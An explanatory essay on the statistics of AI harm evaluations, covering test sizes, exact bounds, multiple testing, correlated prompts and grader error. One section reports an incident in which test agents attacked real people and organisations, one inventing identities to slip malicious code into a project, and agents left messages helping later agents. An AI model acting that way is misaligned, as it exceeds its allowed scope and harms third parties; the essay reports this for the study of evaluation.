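Researchers often treat a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, researchers claimed equivalence after an ordinary test for a difference gave a non-significant result. Only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

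Claims of no effect often rest on trials that were too small to detect one. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) cites a 1978 review of 71 "negative" trials, only 6% of which had at least 90% power to detect a 25% improvement. AI evaluations can have the same weakness. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) applies statistical tests to published evaluation data and finds that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent lacked the power to support the policy claims made alongside them.

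An evaluator can avoid the mistake by testing both null hypotheses and allowing three verdicts. The verdict is "harm shown" if the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that the harm rate is 0.2% or less, "harm ruled out" if they can reject the hypothesis that it is 1% or more, and "inconclusive" if they can reject neither. Tanboga describes a similar procedure, conditional equivalence testing. Researchers first test for a difference and, if they do not find one, test whether any difference is smaller than a margin. If they can show neither, the trial is inconclusive.

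The next table shows which counts lead to each verdict when both tests use a 5% limit. The last two columns give the chance of clearing a model whose harm rate is 1%.

| Trials | Harm ruled out | Inconclusive | Harm shown | False negative rate if only "ruled out" clears | False negative rate if "inconclusive" also clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never | 0 or 1 | 2 or more | 0% | 74% |
| 300 | 0 | 1 or 2 | 3 or more | 4.9% | 42% |
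| 775 | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 or more | 4.9% | 11% |

Testers may be tempted to report an inconclusive result as "no harm found", especially when they counted no harmful results. If the people deciding on release read this as "harm ruled out", they will approve 74% of models that cause harm at the unacceptable rate after a hundred-trial test. With 775 trials, few results are inconclusive, so the wording matters much less.

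A very large test can reject both null hypotheses. For example, ten harmful outputs in 2,000 trials are too many for a harm rate of 0.2% and too few for 1%. The rate probably lies between the two, where neither verdict counts as an error. The evaluator should report both findings, since "harm shown" alone would suggest that the rate had reached 1%.

Weak elicitation can hide a capability, so an evaluator who reports "harm ruled out" should also state the elicitation method. Success on a dangerous task is more conclusive than failure because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, a model that completes the task certainly has the capability.

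Someone must still decide what to do with a model whose test result is inconclusive. A developer that adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a capability is presuming harm when it makes that decision. It can still report the result as inconclusive, so that readers do not mistake the precaution for a finding of harm.

### Testing for many harms at once

Developers usually test a model for several harms, such as help with cyber attacks, fraud and weapons, and each extra test is another opportunity for error. FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) shows that a drug with no effect on any of ten independent measures has a 22% chance of appearing to work on at least one, if the chance of a false positive on each measure is 2.5%.

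Suppose the developer runs 775 trials for each of 20 harms, presumes that the model is acceptable, and flags it if any harm occurs at least five times. An acceptable model has a 2.1% chance of failing each test, but a 34% chance of failing at least one. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the 5% error limit by the number of tests, which gives each test a limit of 0.25%. The developer then flags the model only if a harm occurs at least seven times. The chance of flagging an acceptable model falls to about 2%, but the chance of missing a given harm that occurs at the unacceptable rate rises from 11% to 34%. With this correction, adding tests for trivial harms would make the tests for serious ones less sensitive.

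If the developer instead presumes harm, the null hypothesis for the whole set of tests is that at least one harm is at or above the unacceptable rate, and the developer clears the model only if it passes all 20 tests. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Suppose the model is unacceptable in only one respect, such as help with fraud. It has at most a 5% chance of passing the fraud test, and having to pass the other 19 can only make clearance less likely. The developer therefore doesn't need to lower each test's 5% limit to account for running 20 tests, even if the tests are correlated.

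The disadvantage is that acceptable models often fail. A model with a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests has only a 12% chance of passing them all. With 775 trials per harm and a pass mark of three, the chances are 93% for each test and 22% for all 20. The FDA describes the same loss of power in drug trials. If a trial has 80% power for each of two independent measures, its chance of success on both is only 64%. The FDA advises against requiring success on more than two measures unless the additional ones are clinically very important.

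Loosening the limit for each test would let more acceptable models through, but the FDA rejects this approach for drugs, and it would be risky for AI models too. If the developer allowed a 20% error rate in each test, a model that was harmful only in helping with fraud could have up to a 20% chance of being cleared. Larger tests would work better. With 1,312 trials per harm and a pass mark of seven, the chance of passing a harmful model stays below 5%, while a model with a rate of 0.2% for every harm has about an 89% chance of passing all 20 tests.

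The developer could instead run a single test that counts harmful outputs of all types together. That avoids the multiple-testing problem but can make a serious harm hard to see among more common, less serious ones. The FDA similarly warns about combining medical outcomes of very different importance.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose the Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluators who want to show that several capabilities are absent. Whether evaluators need a correction depends on what they are trying to show.

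| Claim to be proved | Null hypothesis for each harm | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| At least one harm exceeds the acceptable rate | Acceptable | Bonferroni, to limit false flags |
| Every harm is below the unacceptable rate | Harmful | Require every test to pass, with no correction |
| Every harm on a list of those ruled out is below the unacceptable rate | Harmful | Bonferroni, to limit false entries on the list |
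| At least one harm is below the unacceptable rate | Harmful | Simes |

The Bonferroni correction is useful when the evaluator publishes a list of the tests a model passed, even if it failed others. Without the correction, a model that is harmful in all 20 respects would have a good chance of passing at least one test by luck, which would put a false assurance on the list. But the correction is a poor choice for a release rule that requires the model to pass every test. With 775 trials per harm, it would lower each pass mark from three to zero, and an acceptable model would have almost no chance of passing all 20 tests.

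The Simes method ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its own limit. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. With 20 tests and a 5% significance level, the limit is 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the second smallest, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the evaluator can conclude that at least one harm is below the unacceptable rate. This is of little use for a release decision because the other 19 harms could still be unacceptable.

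Hochberg's procedure, which the FDA lists among its methods, extends this idea to identify which harms the evaluator can rule out. If all 20 p-values are at most 5%, the evaluator can rule out all 20 harms, as with the intersection-union test. If the tests are independent or have a suitable kind of positive correlation, an evaluator who wants both a release verdict and a list of the harms ruled out would therefore lose less power with Hochberg's procedure than with Bonferroni.

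### When every model fails

Presuming harm is useful only if an acceptable model has a reasonable chance of passing. In the running example, even a hundred clean trials are too few to reject the null hypothesis that the model is harmful at the 5% limit, so every model fails. A fail is then equally probable for acceptable and harmful models, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the developer learns nothing from it.

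Moore and Moore (2013) raised a milder version of this objection to the EPA's reversed test. They warned that presuming wastewater toxic raises the risk of false failures, particularly when the test organisms vary a great deal in their responses. A plant could then appear to violate its permit because of noisy measurements. Their objection is strongest where the operator has no practical way to reduce the noise. An operator who can afford more measurements has a reason to take them, because they reduce the risk of a false failure.

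Before testing a model, evaluators can check whether the result could be informative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) proposes a similar step for content moderation on online platforms. Platforms would specify in advance when a check is capable of finding a problem, and would report the result as "uninformative rather than clean" when it is not. An evaluator who presumes harm should also work out whether any result could clear the model, because if none could, a flag is just as uninformative.

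The release rule can help determine when presuming harm is worth the extra testing. Without any test data, withholding the model is the better choice if L multiplied by the prior odds of harm is greater than 1. At a 10% prior probability of harm, that means any L above 9. For a milder harm with an L of 2, the developer should release the model unless the test provides enough evidence of harm, and one harmful output in 100 trials would not be enough. At an L of 100, the same result would justify withholding the model or testing it further.

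Even when a test is too small to clear a model, the evaluator can report an upper bound on the harm rate instead of only flagging the model. For example, one harmful output in 100 trials gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 4.7%. The developer cannot claim that the rate is below 1%, but it does have evidence that the rate is below 5%.

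## How many trials a harm-rate claim needs

A hundred trials are too few to show that a harm rate is below 1%, even if none produces a harmful output. The number needed depends on the two harm rates, the two error limits and how many harmful outputs the developer will allow. It also depends on whether the trials are independent, and prompts in a test set often aren't.

### Allowing no harmful outputs

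The simplest plan clears the model only if every trial is clean. At a harm rate of p_u, each trial has a probability of 1 − p_u of being clean, so the probability that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p_u)ⁿ. This is the false negative rate, and the developer wants it to be no higher than b:

(1 − p_u)ⁿ ≤ b

Taking logarithms gives the number of trials (the inequality turns round because ln(1 − p_u) is negative):

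n ≥ ln(b) / ln(1 − p_u)

With b at 5% and p_u at 1%, the right side is 298.1, so the developer needs 299 clean trials.

Solved for the rate, the same equation gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n trials without harm. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for early trials of new treatments and use it to choose the number of patients. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take an additional protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no adverse events.

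When n trials produce no harm, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the harm rate at about 3/n. It works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for a small rate p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, when a report covers more than 30 patients. For 100 clean trials, the rule gives 3% and the exact bound is 2.95%. For ten, it gives 30% and the exact bound is 26%. By the same rule, ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000.

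These are one-sided bounds, which put the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/n. For 520 clean trials, the one-sided upper limit is 0.57% and the two-sided one is 0.71%. If a developer reports only "the 95% limit", readers can't tell which one it is.

The 299-trial plan keeps false negatives to 5%, but it fails 45% of acceptable models.

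### Allowing a few

The developer can fail fewer acceptable models by running more trials and raising the pass mark. If the pass mark is c, the false negative rate is the probability that a model at the unacceptable rate produces c or fewer harmful outputs:

Σ (from k = 0 to c) C(n, k) · p_uᵏ · (1 − p_u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials are harmful. For each pass mark, the developer finds the smallest n for which this sum is at most b. The table gives exact results for the running example.

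| Limit on false negatives (b) | Harmful outputs allowed | Trials needed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 299 | 45% |
| 5% | 1 | 473 | 24% |
| 5% | 2 | 628 | 13% |
| 5% | 3 | 773 | 7.1% |
| 5% | 4 | 913 | 3.8% |
| 1% | 0 | 459 | 60% |
| 1% | 4 | 1,157 | 8.5% |
| 1% | 5 | 1,307 | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 688 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 1,957 | 4.6% |

Longer tests better separate unacceptable models from acceptable ones. In 299 trials, an unacceptable model averages about three harmful outputs and an acceptable model averages 0.6, and the counts often overlap. In 913 trials, the averages are 9.1 and 1.8, and a pass mark of four falls between them. The 775-trial test used earlier is the 773-trial plan rounded up.

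A stricter limit on false negatives requires more trials or produces more false positives. If the developer also wants to keep false positives to 5%, lowering b from 5% to 1% raises the size of the test from 913 trials to 1,307, and lowering it to 0.1% raises it to 1,957. A developer who can run only 775 trials could still meet the 1% limit by cutting the pass mark from three to one, but would then fail 46% of acceptable models. If no harmful outputs are allowed, a stricter b increases both the number of trials and the rate of false positives, because a longer test gives an acceptable model more chances to fail.

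The gap between the two rates affects the number of trials needed at least as much as the error limits do. If the developer considered 0.5% acceptable instead of 0.2%, keeping both errors to 5% would take about 3,100 trials instead of 913.

### The exact bound for any count

The zero-failure bound is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, which C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For k harmful outputs in n trials, the 95% upper bound is the harm rate at which a model would produce k or fewer harmful outputs exactly 5% of the time. A higher rate would make such a low count even less likely. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution without approximation.

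The bound and the pass mark always lead to the same verdict. Three harmful outputs in 775 trials give an upper bound just below 1%, and four give about 1.2%, so clearing the model if the bound is below 1% is the same as allowing up to three harmful outputs. The bound is more useful to outsiders. A regulator who considers 0.5% unacceptable can compare the bound with that figure, but would learn little from a report that the model passed at 1%. Kaur points out that publishing the bound takes a developer no extra work, since it needs only the number of harmful outputs and the number of trials.

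### Comparing two models takes more trials

Developers often claim that a new model is safer than the last one. Showing this takes many more trials than putting an upper limit on one model's harm rate, because both models' counts contain sampling error and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances.

Suppose the old model has a harm rate of 1% and the new one 0.2%. If the developer runs 628 trials of the new model and allows at most two harmful outputs, it has an 87% chance of showing that the new model's rate is below 1%. The developer needs roughly 1,150 trials of each model, or 2,300 in total, for an 80% chance of showing that the new model is safer than the old one, using a one-sided test at the 5% significance level.

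Running the same prompts on both models reduces the number of trials needed, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing the scores prompt by prompt. This reduction is limited for rare harms. In this example, the variance of the difference falls by only a third even if every prompt that elicits harm from the new model also elicits it from the old one.

### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

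Kaur calculated what eight widely used test suites could show about a model, without running any of them. The calculation used the number of prompts in each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all eight, based on published estimates. To estimate each suite's power to compare two models, Kaur simulated 8,000 pairs of test runs in which one model had a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%. Power was the share of pairs in which a one-sided statistical test at the 5% significance level detected the difference.

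The next table gives Kaur's power figures for four suites, with the chance that a harmful model would produce no harmful output on a suite of that size.

| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean result at a rate of 1% | Chance of a clean result at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 1.8% | 67% |
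| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 0.5% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | Under 0.1% | 12% |

None of the eight has enough prompts to reach the usual 80% power for the comparison, which would take about 3,679 per model, or 4,670 with a two-sided test. But seven have at least the 299 needed to keep the false-negative rate to 5% when the harm rate is 1%.

A clean result on most of these suites is weak evidence against a harm rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate has a 73% chance of producing no harmful outputs on StrongREJECT's 313 prompts. Reducing the chance of a false negative to 5% takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight suites contains. Counting harmful outputs becomes impractical for rates below about 1 in 10,000.

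The audit is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a company's research group. The clean-result figures follow from the formula (1 − p)ⁿ, so anyone can check them. The power figures depend on the assumed harm rates, which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative". If the harm rate were 8%, half of the suites would have enough power to detect a halving of that rate.

The lowest and highest power figures also come from suites poorly suited to the question. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless requests that show whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. Kaur includes them because developers cite all eight suites in support of the same kind of claim. The more relevant figure is the power of about 20% for AdvBench and HarmBench, which do try to elicit harm.

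Even these figures are probably too high for the smallest suites. Kaur's simulated test uses a normal approximation, under which three harmful outputs in 250 trials differ significantly from none in 250 (p = 4%). Fisher's exact test, which directly calculates how often chance would split the three outputs this way, gives p = 12%.

### Why ordinary error bars fail

The usual error bar on a percentage comes from the same normal approximation. If a share p̂ of n outputs is harmful, the 95% interval is

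p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Miller recommends error bars of this kind for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, agree that these error bars work with thousands of questions, but argue against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred. When no output is harmful, p̂ and the width of the interval are both zero, which wrongly implies that the model has been proved safe. When a few outputs are harmful, the lower end of the interval can be below zero. The problem also arises in medical research, where, according to *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), the common approximate methods cannot be used when a study has no adverse events.

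| Result | Normal 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 26% to 88% |

Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and measured how often the intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time.

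That shortfall understates the problem for low harm rates, because most of the simulated rates were far from zero, where the approximation works best. In the running example, with a harm rate of 1% and 100 trials, the normal interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time. It misses the true rate whenever the test finds no harmful outputs, which is when a developer most wants to quote it. Even a few thousand trials may not be enough, because the approximation also needs a reasonable number of harmful outputs. Two harmful outputs in 2,000 trials, for example, give an interval that extends below zero.

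Bootstrapping, another popular method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the test results. If a test produces a hundred clean outputs, every new sample is also clean, so bootstrapping wrongly estimates zero uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues found that it performed poorly on small tests in general.

They recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval that treats all rates as equally likely before the test. They consider Clopper-Pearson intervals wider than necessary. That preference is reasonable for most benchmarks, but the exact Clopper-Pearson bound has an advantage in release decisions because its error limit holds at every harm rate. After 100 clean trials, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is 2.6%, but a model with a harm rate of 2.6% would produce 100 clean trials 7% of the time. A developer who used the Wilson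 bound would therefore break a promise to keep false negatives to 5%.

### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Small tests are common where each trial is expensive. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026. The following month, a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

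A model that succeeds in three out of ten attempts could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, as the exact intervals in the last table show. The interval for six out of ten overlaps with most of that range. If the two versions were equally capable, Fisher's exact test gives an 18% chance of a gap at least this large in the newer one's favour, so these attempts alone are weak evidence that the newer version is better. AISI had other evidence of improvement. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before.

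Three successes in ten trials are still enough for some decisions. If a developer considered a 1% success rate unacceptable, a model with that rate would succeed three or more times in only about one in 9,000 such tests. Ten trials can therefore be enough to flag a model, even though they cannot measure its success rate well. They are far too few to clear a model, because even ten failures would leave an upper bound of 26% on its success rate.

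### Prompts that resemble each other

These calculations assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families, such as one request phrased ten ways. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so testers learn less from ten versions than from ten unrelated requests.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ, which is the correlation between the outcomes of two trials in the same group. It is 0 if the outcomes are no more alike than those of trials in different groups, and 1 if they always agree. For a group of m trials with harm rate p, the variance of the number of harmful outputs is

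m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the variance would be m · p(1 − p). The extra term arises because each outcome is correlated with the m − 1 others in its group. The factor in square brackets is called the design effect, and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. If 775 prompts come in groups of ten and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the prompts estimate the harm rate as precisely as about 408 independent ones would.

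Clustering makes the number of harmful outputs vary more from test to test, so good and bad models are harder to tell apart and both errors become more likely. The beta-binomial model accounts for this by letting the harm rate vary from group to group. Under this model, for the 775-trial test with three harmful outputs allowed, a ρ of 0.1 raises the false negative rate from 4.9% to about 12% and the false positive rate from 7% to about 13%.

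Kaur advises against putting the effective sample size into the exact formulas, because the design effect describes the variance and not the probability of a particular count. To make up for clustering in groups of ten, the design effect gives 568 prompts for the 299-trial plan, while the beta-binomial model gives 430.

The correlation varies widely between test sets. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated it for mathematics problems made from shared templates and for programming tasks from shared software repositories.

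| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect, groups of ten | What 775 prompts are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.037 (programming tasks from one repository) | 1.33 | 581 |
| 0.1 (the example above) | 1.9 | 408 |
| 0.74 (mathematics problems from one template) | 7.66 | 101 |

The 0.74 figure is for scores averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, and scores from single attempts would be less alike. Neither figure comes from a harm test, so a developer cannot simply use either for one.

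Ordinary error bars do not show the problem. Qiu compared tests of 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates with tests of 100 problems from only ten. The standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 percentage points to 9.2, but the usual 95% intervals stayed about as wide, so the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

Miller corrects for related questions with a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On a set of 2,500 mathematics questions, made by translating 250 questions into ten languages, this nearly doubled the standard error. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. The correction is reliable only with enough groups and enough harmful outputs. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals were still too narrow on small tests. When a test produces no harmful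 outputs, the clustered standard error is zero, like the ordinary one.

Testers can also estimate ρ from other data. Qiu used results on 15 mathematics questions to predict how much the standard deviation would grow on problems made from 85 others. The typical prediction was a factor of 3.49, compared with a measured 3.52, although individual predictions were off by up to 16%. For the programming tasks, results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. An AI developer could use results from its previous models in the same way to decide how many prompt families a new test needs.

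The best use of a fixed budget is usually to write more families and fewer versions of each. Sampling the same prompt repeatedly helps less, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

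Repeated sampling is still worthwhile for harms that a prompt produces only some of the time, but responses to the same prompt are not independent, so a developer should not count each one as a separate trial. In the Claude 2 test, for example, one of the four flagged prompts drew harmful responses about half the time.

A test can have very few units. Only six tasks in AISI's main cyber set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. If those six were a random sample of similar tasks, this result would show with 95% confidence only that the model can solve more than 61% of such tasks. More attempts at the same six would not raise that figure. AISI acknowledges that a larger sample could include long tasks that are harder or easier for models.

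Developers seldom publish enough information for readers to make these corrections. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none reported with the correlation between trials.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, AISI discovered that some of the AI agents it was testing had targeted real people and organisations over the internet. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs by seven models and lists 19 such actions in ten of the runs. The rate therefore depends on whether one counts the runs with at least one such action (10 in 122 runs)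 or the actions themselves (19 in 122 runs).

| What is counted | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions, all models | 19 in 122 runs | 0.16 per run |
| Runs with at least one action, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Runs with at least one action, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| Runs with at least one action, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| Runs with at least one action, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

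The first figure is an average that one very active agent could push above 1, so it isn't a probability. The second is a probability, but for a mixture of models that nobody would release together. For a decision about Mythos 5, the relevant figure is nine runs out of 43. The 44 clean runs of the other models give an upper bound of 6.6% for the group as a whole and a looser bound for each model separately.

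Even nine out of 43 may overstate the evidence, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and included instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

If the runs were independent, a model with a 1% rate would almost never produce nine cases in 43 runs. If instead one of the nine led to the other eight, excluding those eight leaves one independent case in 35 runs, and a model with a 1% rate would produce at least one 30% of the time. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but the counts alone are not enough to determine where.

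The conditions also varied between runs. In some, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond its intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings. To estimate a rate for Mythos 5, testers would have to repeat the correctly configured task many times and prevent each agent from finding anything earlier agents had left behind.

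## Vague harm categories and imperfect graders

The sample sizes in the last section apply only if the developer counts harmful outputs correctly. That requires a clear rule for what counts as harmful and a grader who applies it without mistakes, and developers often have neither.

### From "harmful advice" to a number

A developer who wants to count cases of "harmful advice" must first define it, for example as advice that could lead someone to injure themselves or another person. A rubric then turns the definition into questions a grader can answer, such as whether the advice is accurate and detailed enough to follow. If the rubric produces a score, the developer also needs a severity cut-off, the lowest score that counts as harmful (OpenAI used 8 out of 10 in one study with human participants). Finally, a person or a model applies the rubric to each output.

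The definition of harm can cause a wrong verdict even without sampling error. Suppose 0.2% of a model's outputs contain usable dangerous instructions, and another 0.8% discuss a dangerous topic without giving real help. If only the usable instructions do harm, the model is acceptable. But under a broad definition that counts both, its harm rate is 1%, and the 775-trial test that allows at most three harmful outputs flags it 95% of the time.

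A narrow definition leads to the opposite error, a false negative. Suppose another model gives usable dangerous instructions in 1% of its outputs, but the definition counts only instructions that include every step, and only a fifth of them do. The measured rate is then 0.2%, and the same test clears the model 93% of the time. Running more trials would make both errors more likely.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad category of this kind in a study of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The study used 160 prompts that were supposed to ask for violations of AI companies' usage policies. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten prompts were about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's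 policy for one of these, would be borderline for seven and would not violate it for two. The original study had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce the policy.

A precise definition of harm can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting every output that contains the word "hibiscus". Graders would agree almost perfectly, but the count would have nothing to do with safety.

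### What grader errors do to a low harm rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of truly harmful outputs that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of truly harmless outputs that it labels correctly. If the true harm rate is p, the share of outputs that the grader flags is

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term covers the harmful outputs that the grader catches, and the second covers the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

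Suppose the true rate of harmful outputs, p, is 0.1%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 outputs, 100 are harmful, and the grader flags 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The observed rate is therefore about 1.08%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only about 7% of the flagged outputs are harmful. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

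The next table shows what different graders do to the 775-trial test if the developer keeps the pass mark at three.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate, acceptable model (0.2%) | Observed rate, unacceptable model (1%) | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.20% | 1.00% | 7% | 4.9% |
| 80% | 100% | 0.16% | 0.80% | 4% | 13% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.26% | 0.90% | 15% | 8% |
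| 80% | 99% | 1.16% | 1.79% | 98% | Under 0.1% |

A grader with 99% specificity flags 1% of the outputs of a model that never does any harm. The developer could raise the pass mark to allow for these false flags, but the unacceptable model's observed rate would still be only about 1.5 times the acceptable model's, instead of five times. Keeping both the false negative and false positive rates to 5% would then take about 3,900 trials instead of 913.

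Whether the observed rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel out:

(1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)]

If a grader has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, its false positives and false negatives cancel out on average when a model's true harm rate is 4.8%. The measured rate is too high for models below that level and too low for models above it.

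An accurate overall rate doesn't prove that the grader is accurate, because false positives and false negatives can cancel out. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI systems that recommend products and films, used a model as a grader. The grader made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but these errors shifted the overall rate by only four percentage points. The same grader could badly overestimate the rate in a set of outputs with a much lower true rate, because there would be few real cases to miss and many chances for a false positive.

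### Correcting the observed rate

A developer who knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity can work back from the observed rate to the true one. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

and solving for p gives

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. In the example above, the observed rate is 1.079%. Subtracting the 1% false positive rate and dividing by 0.79 gives the true rate of 0.1%.

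The denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator makes the estimate unstable and can sharply widen its confidence interval.

In practice, the developer has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a collection of outputs that both experts and the grader have labelled. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate. Here q is the observed rate in n test outputs, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and the calibration set contains m₁ harmful outputs and m₀ harmless ones:

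[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Suppose the test has 10,000 outputs, and the calibration set has 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful ones. The corrected rate is still 0.1%, but its standard error is 0.42 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from below zero to about 0.9%. If the developer knew the specificity exactly, the standard error would be only 0.13 points. Experts would have to label more than 9,000 harmless calibration outputs, almost as many as there are outputs in the whole test, to make the uncertainty from them as small as the uncertainty from the test itself.

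Small calibration sets can produce corrected rates below zero, which are impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity from only three labels on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, the model grader correctly rejected 91 of 94 negative examples, for an estimated specificity of 96.8%. Any observed rate below 3.2% therefore gave a negative corrected rate, which the researchers set to zero. In a harm test, readers could mistake such a zero for evidence of safety, even though it may only mean the calibration set was too small.

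The same researchers calculated the confidence interval so that it included the uncertainty about the grader. They repeated the correction 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the test outputs as on the calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate can stay unbiased even if the two sets contain different shares of positive cases, whereas some newer methods become biased. This is useful for harm tests, because a random calibration set of 1,000 outputs might contain only one or two harmful ones, and the developer will want to add more. These should be as hard to recognise as the harmful outputs the model produces. If they are all blatant, the developer will overestimate the grader's sensitivity and so underestimate the harm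 rate.

### Checking the outputs that the grader passed

No correction helps if the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a model grader that caught about a fifth of known defects. In one batch it flagged no outputs, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed rate is zero, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative, whatever the grader's sensitivity.

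In a two-stage review, experts check every output the grader flags and a random sample of the rest, so they can find harmful outputs the grader missed.

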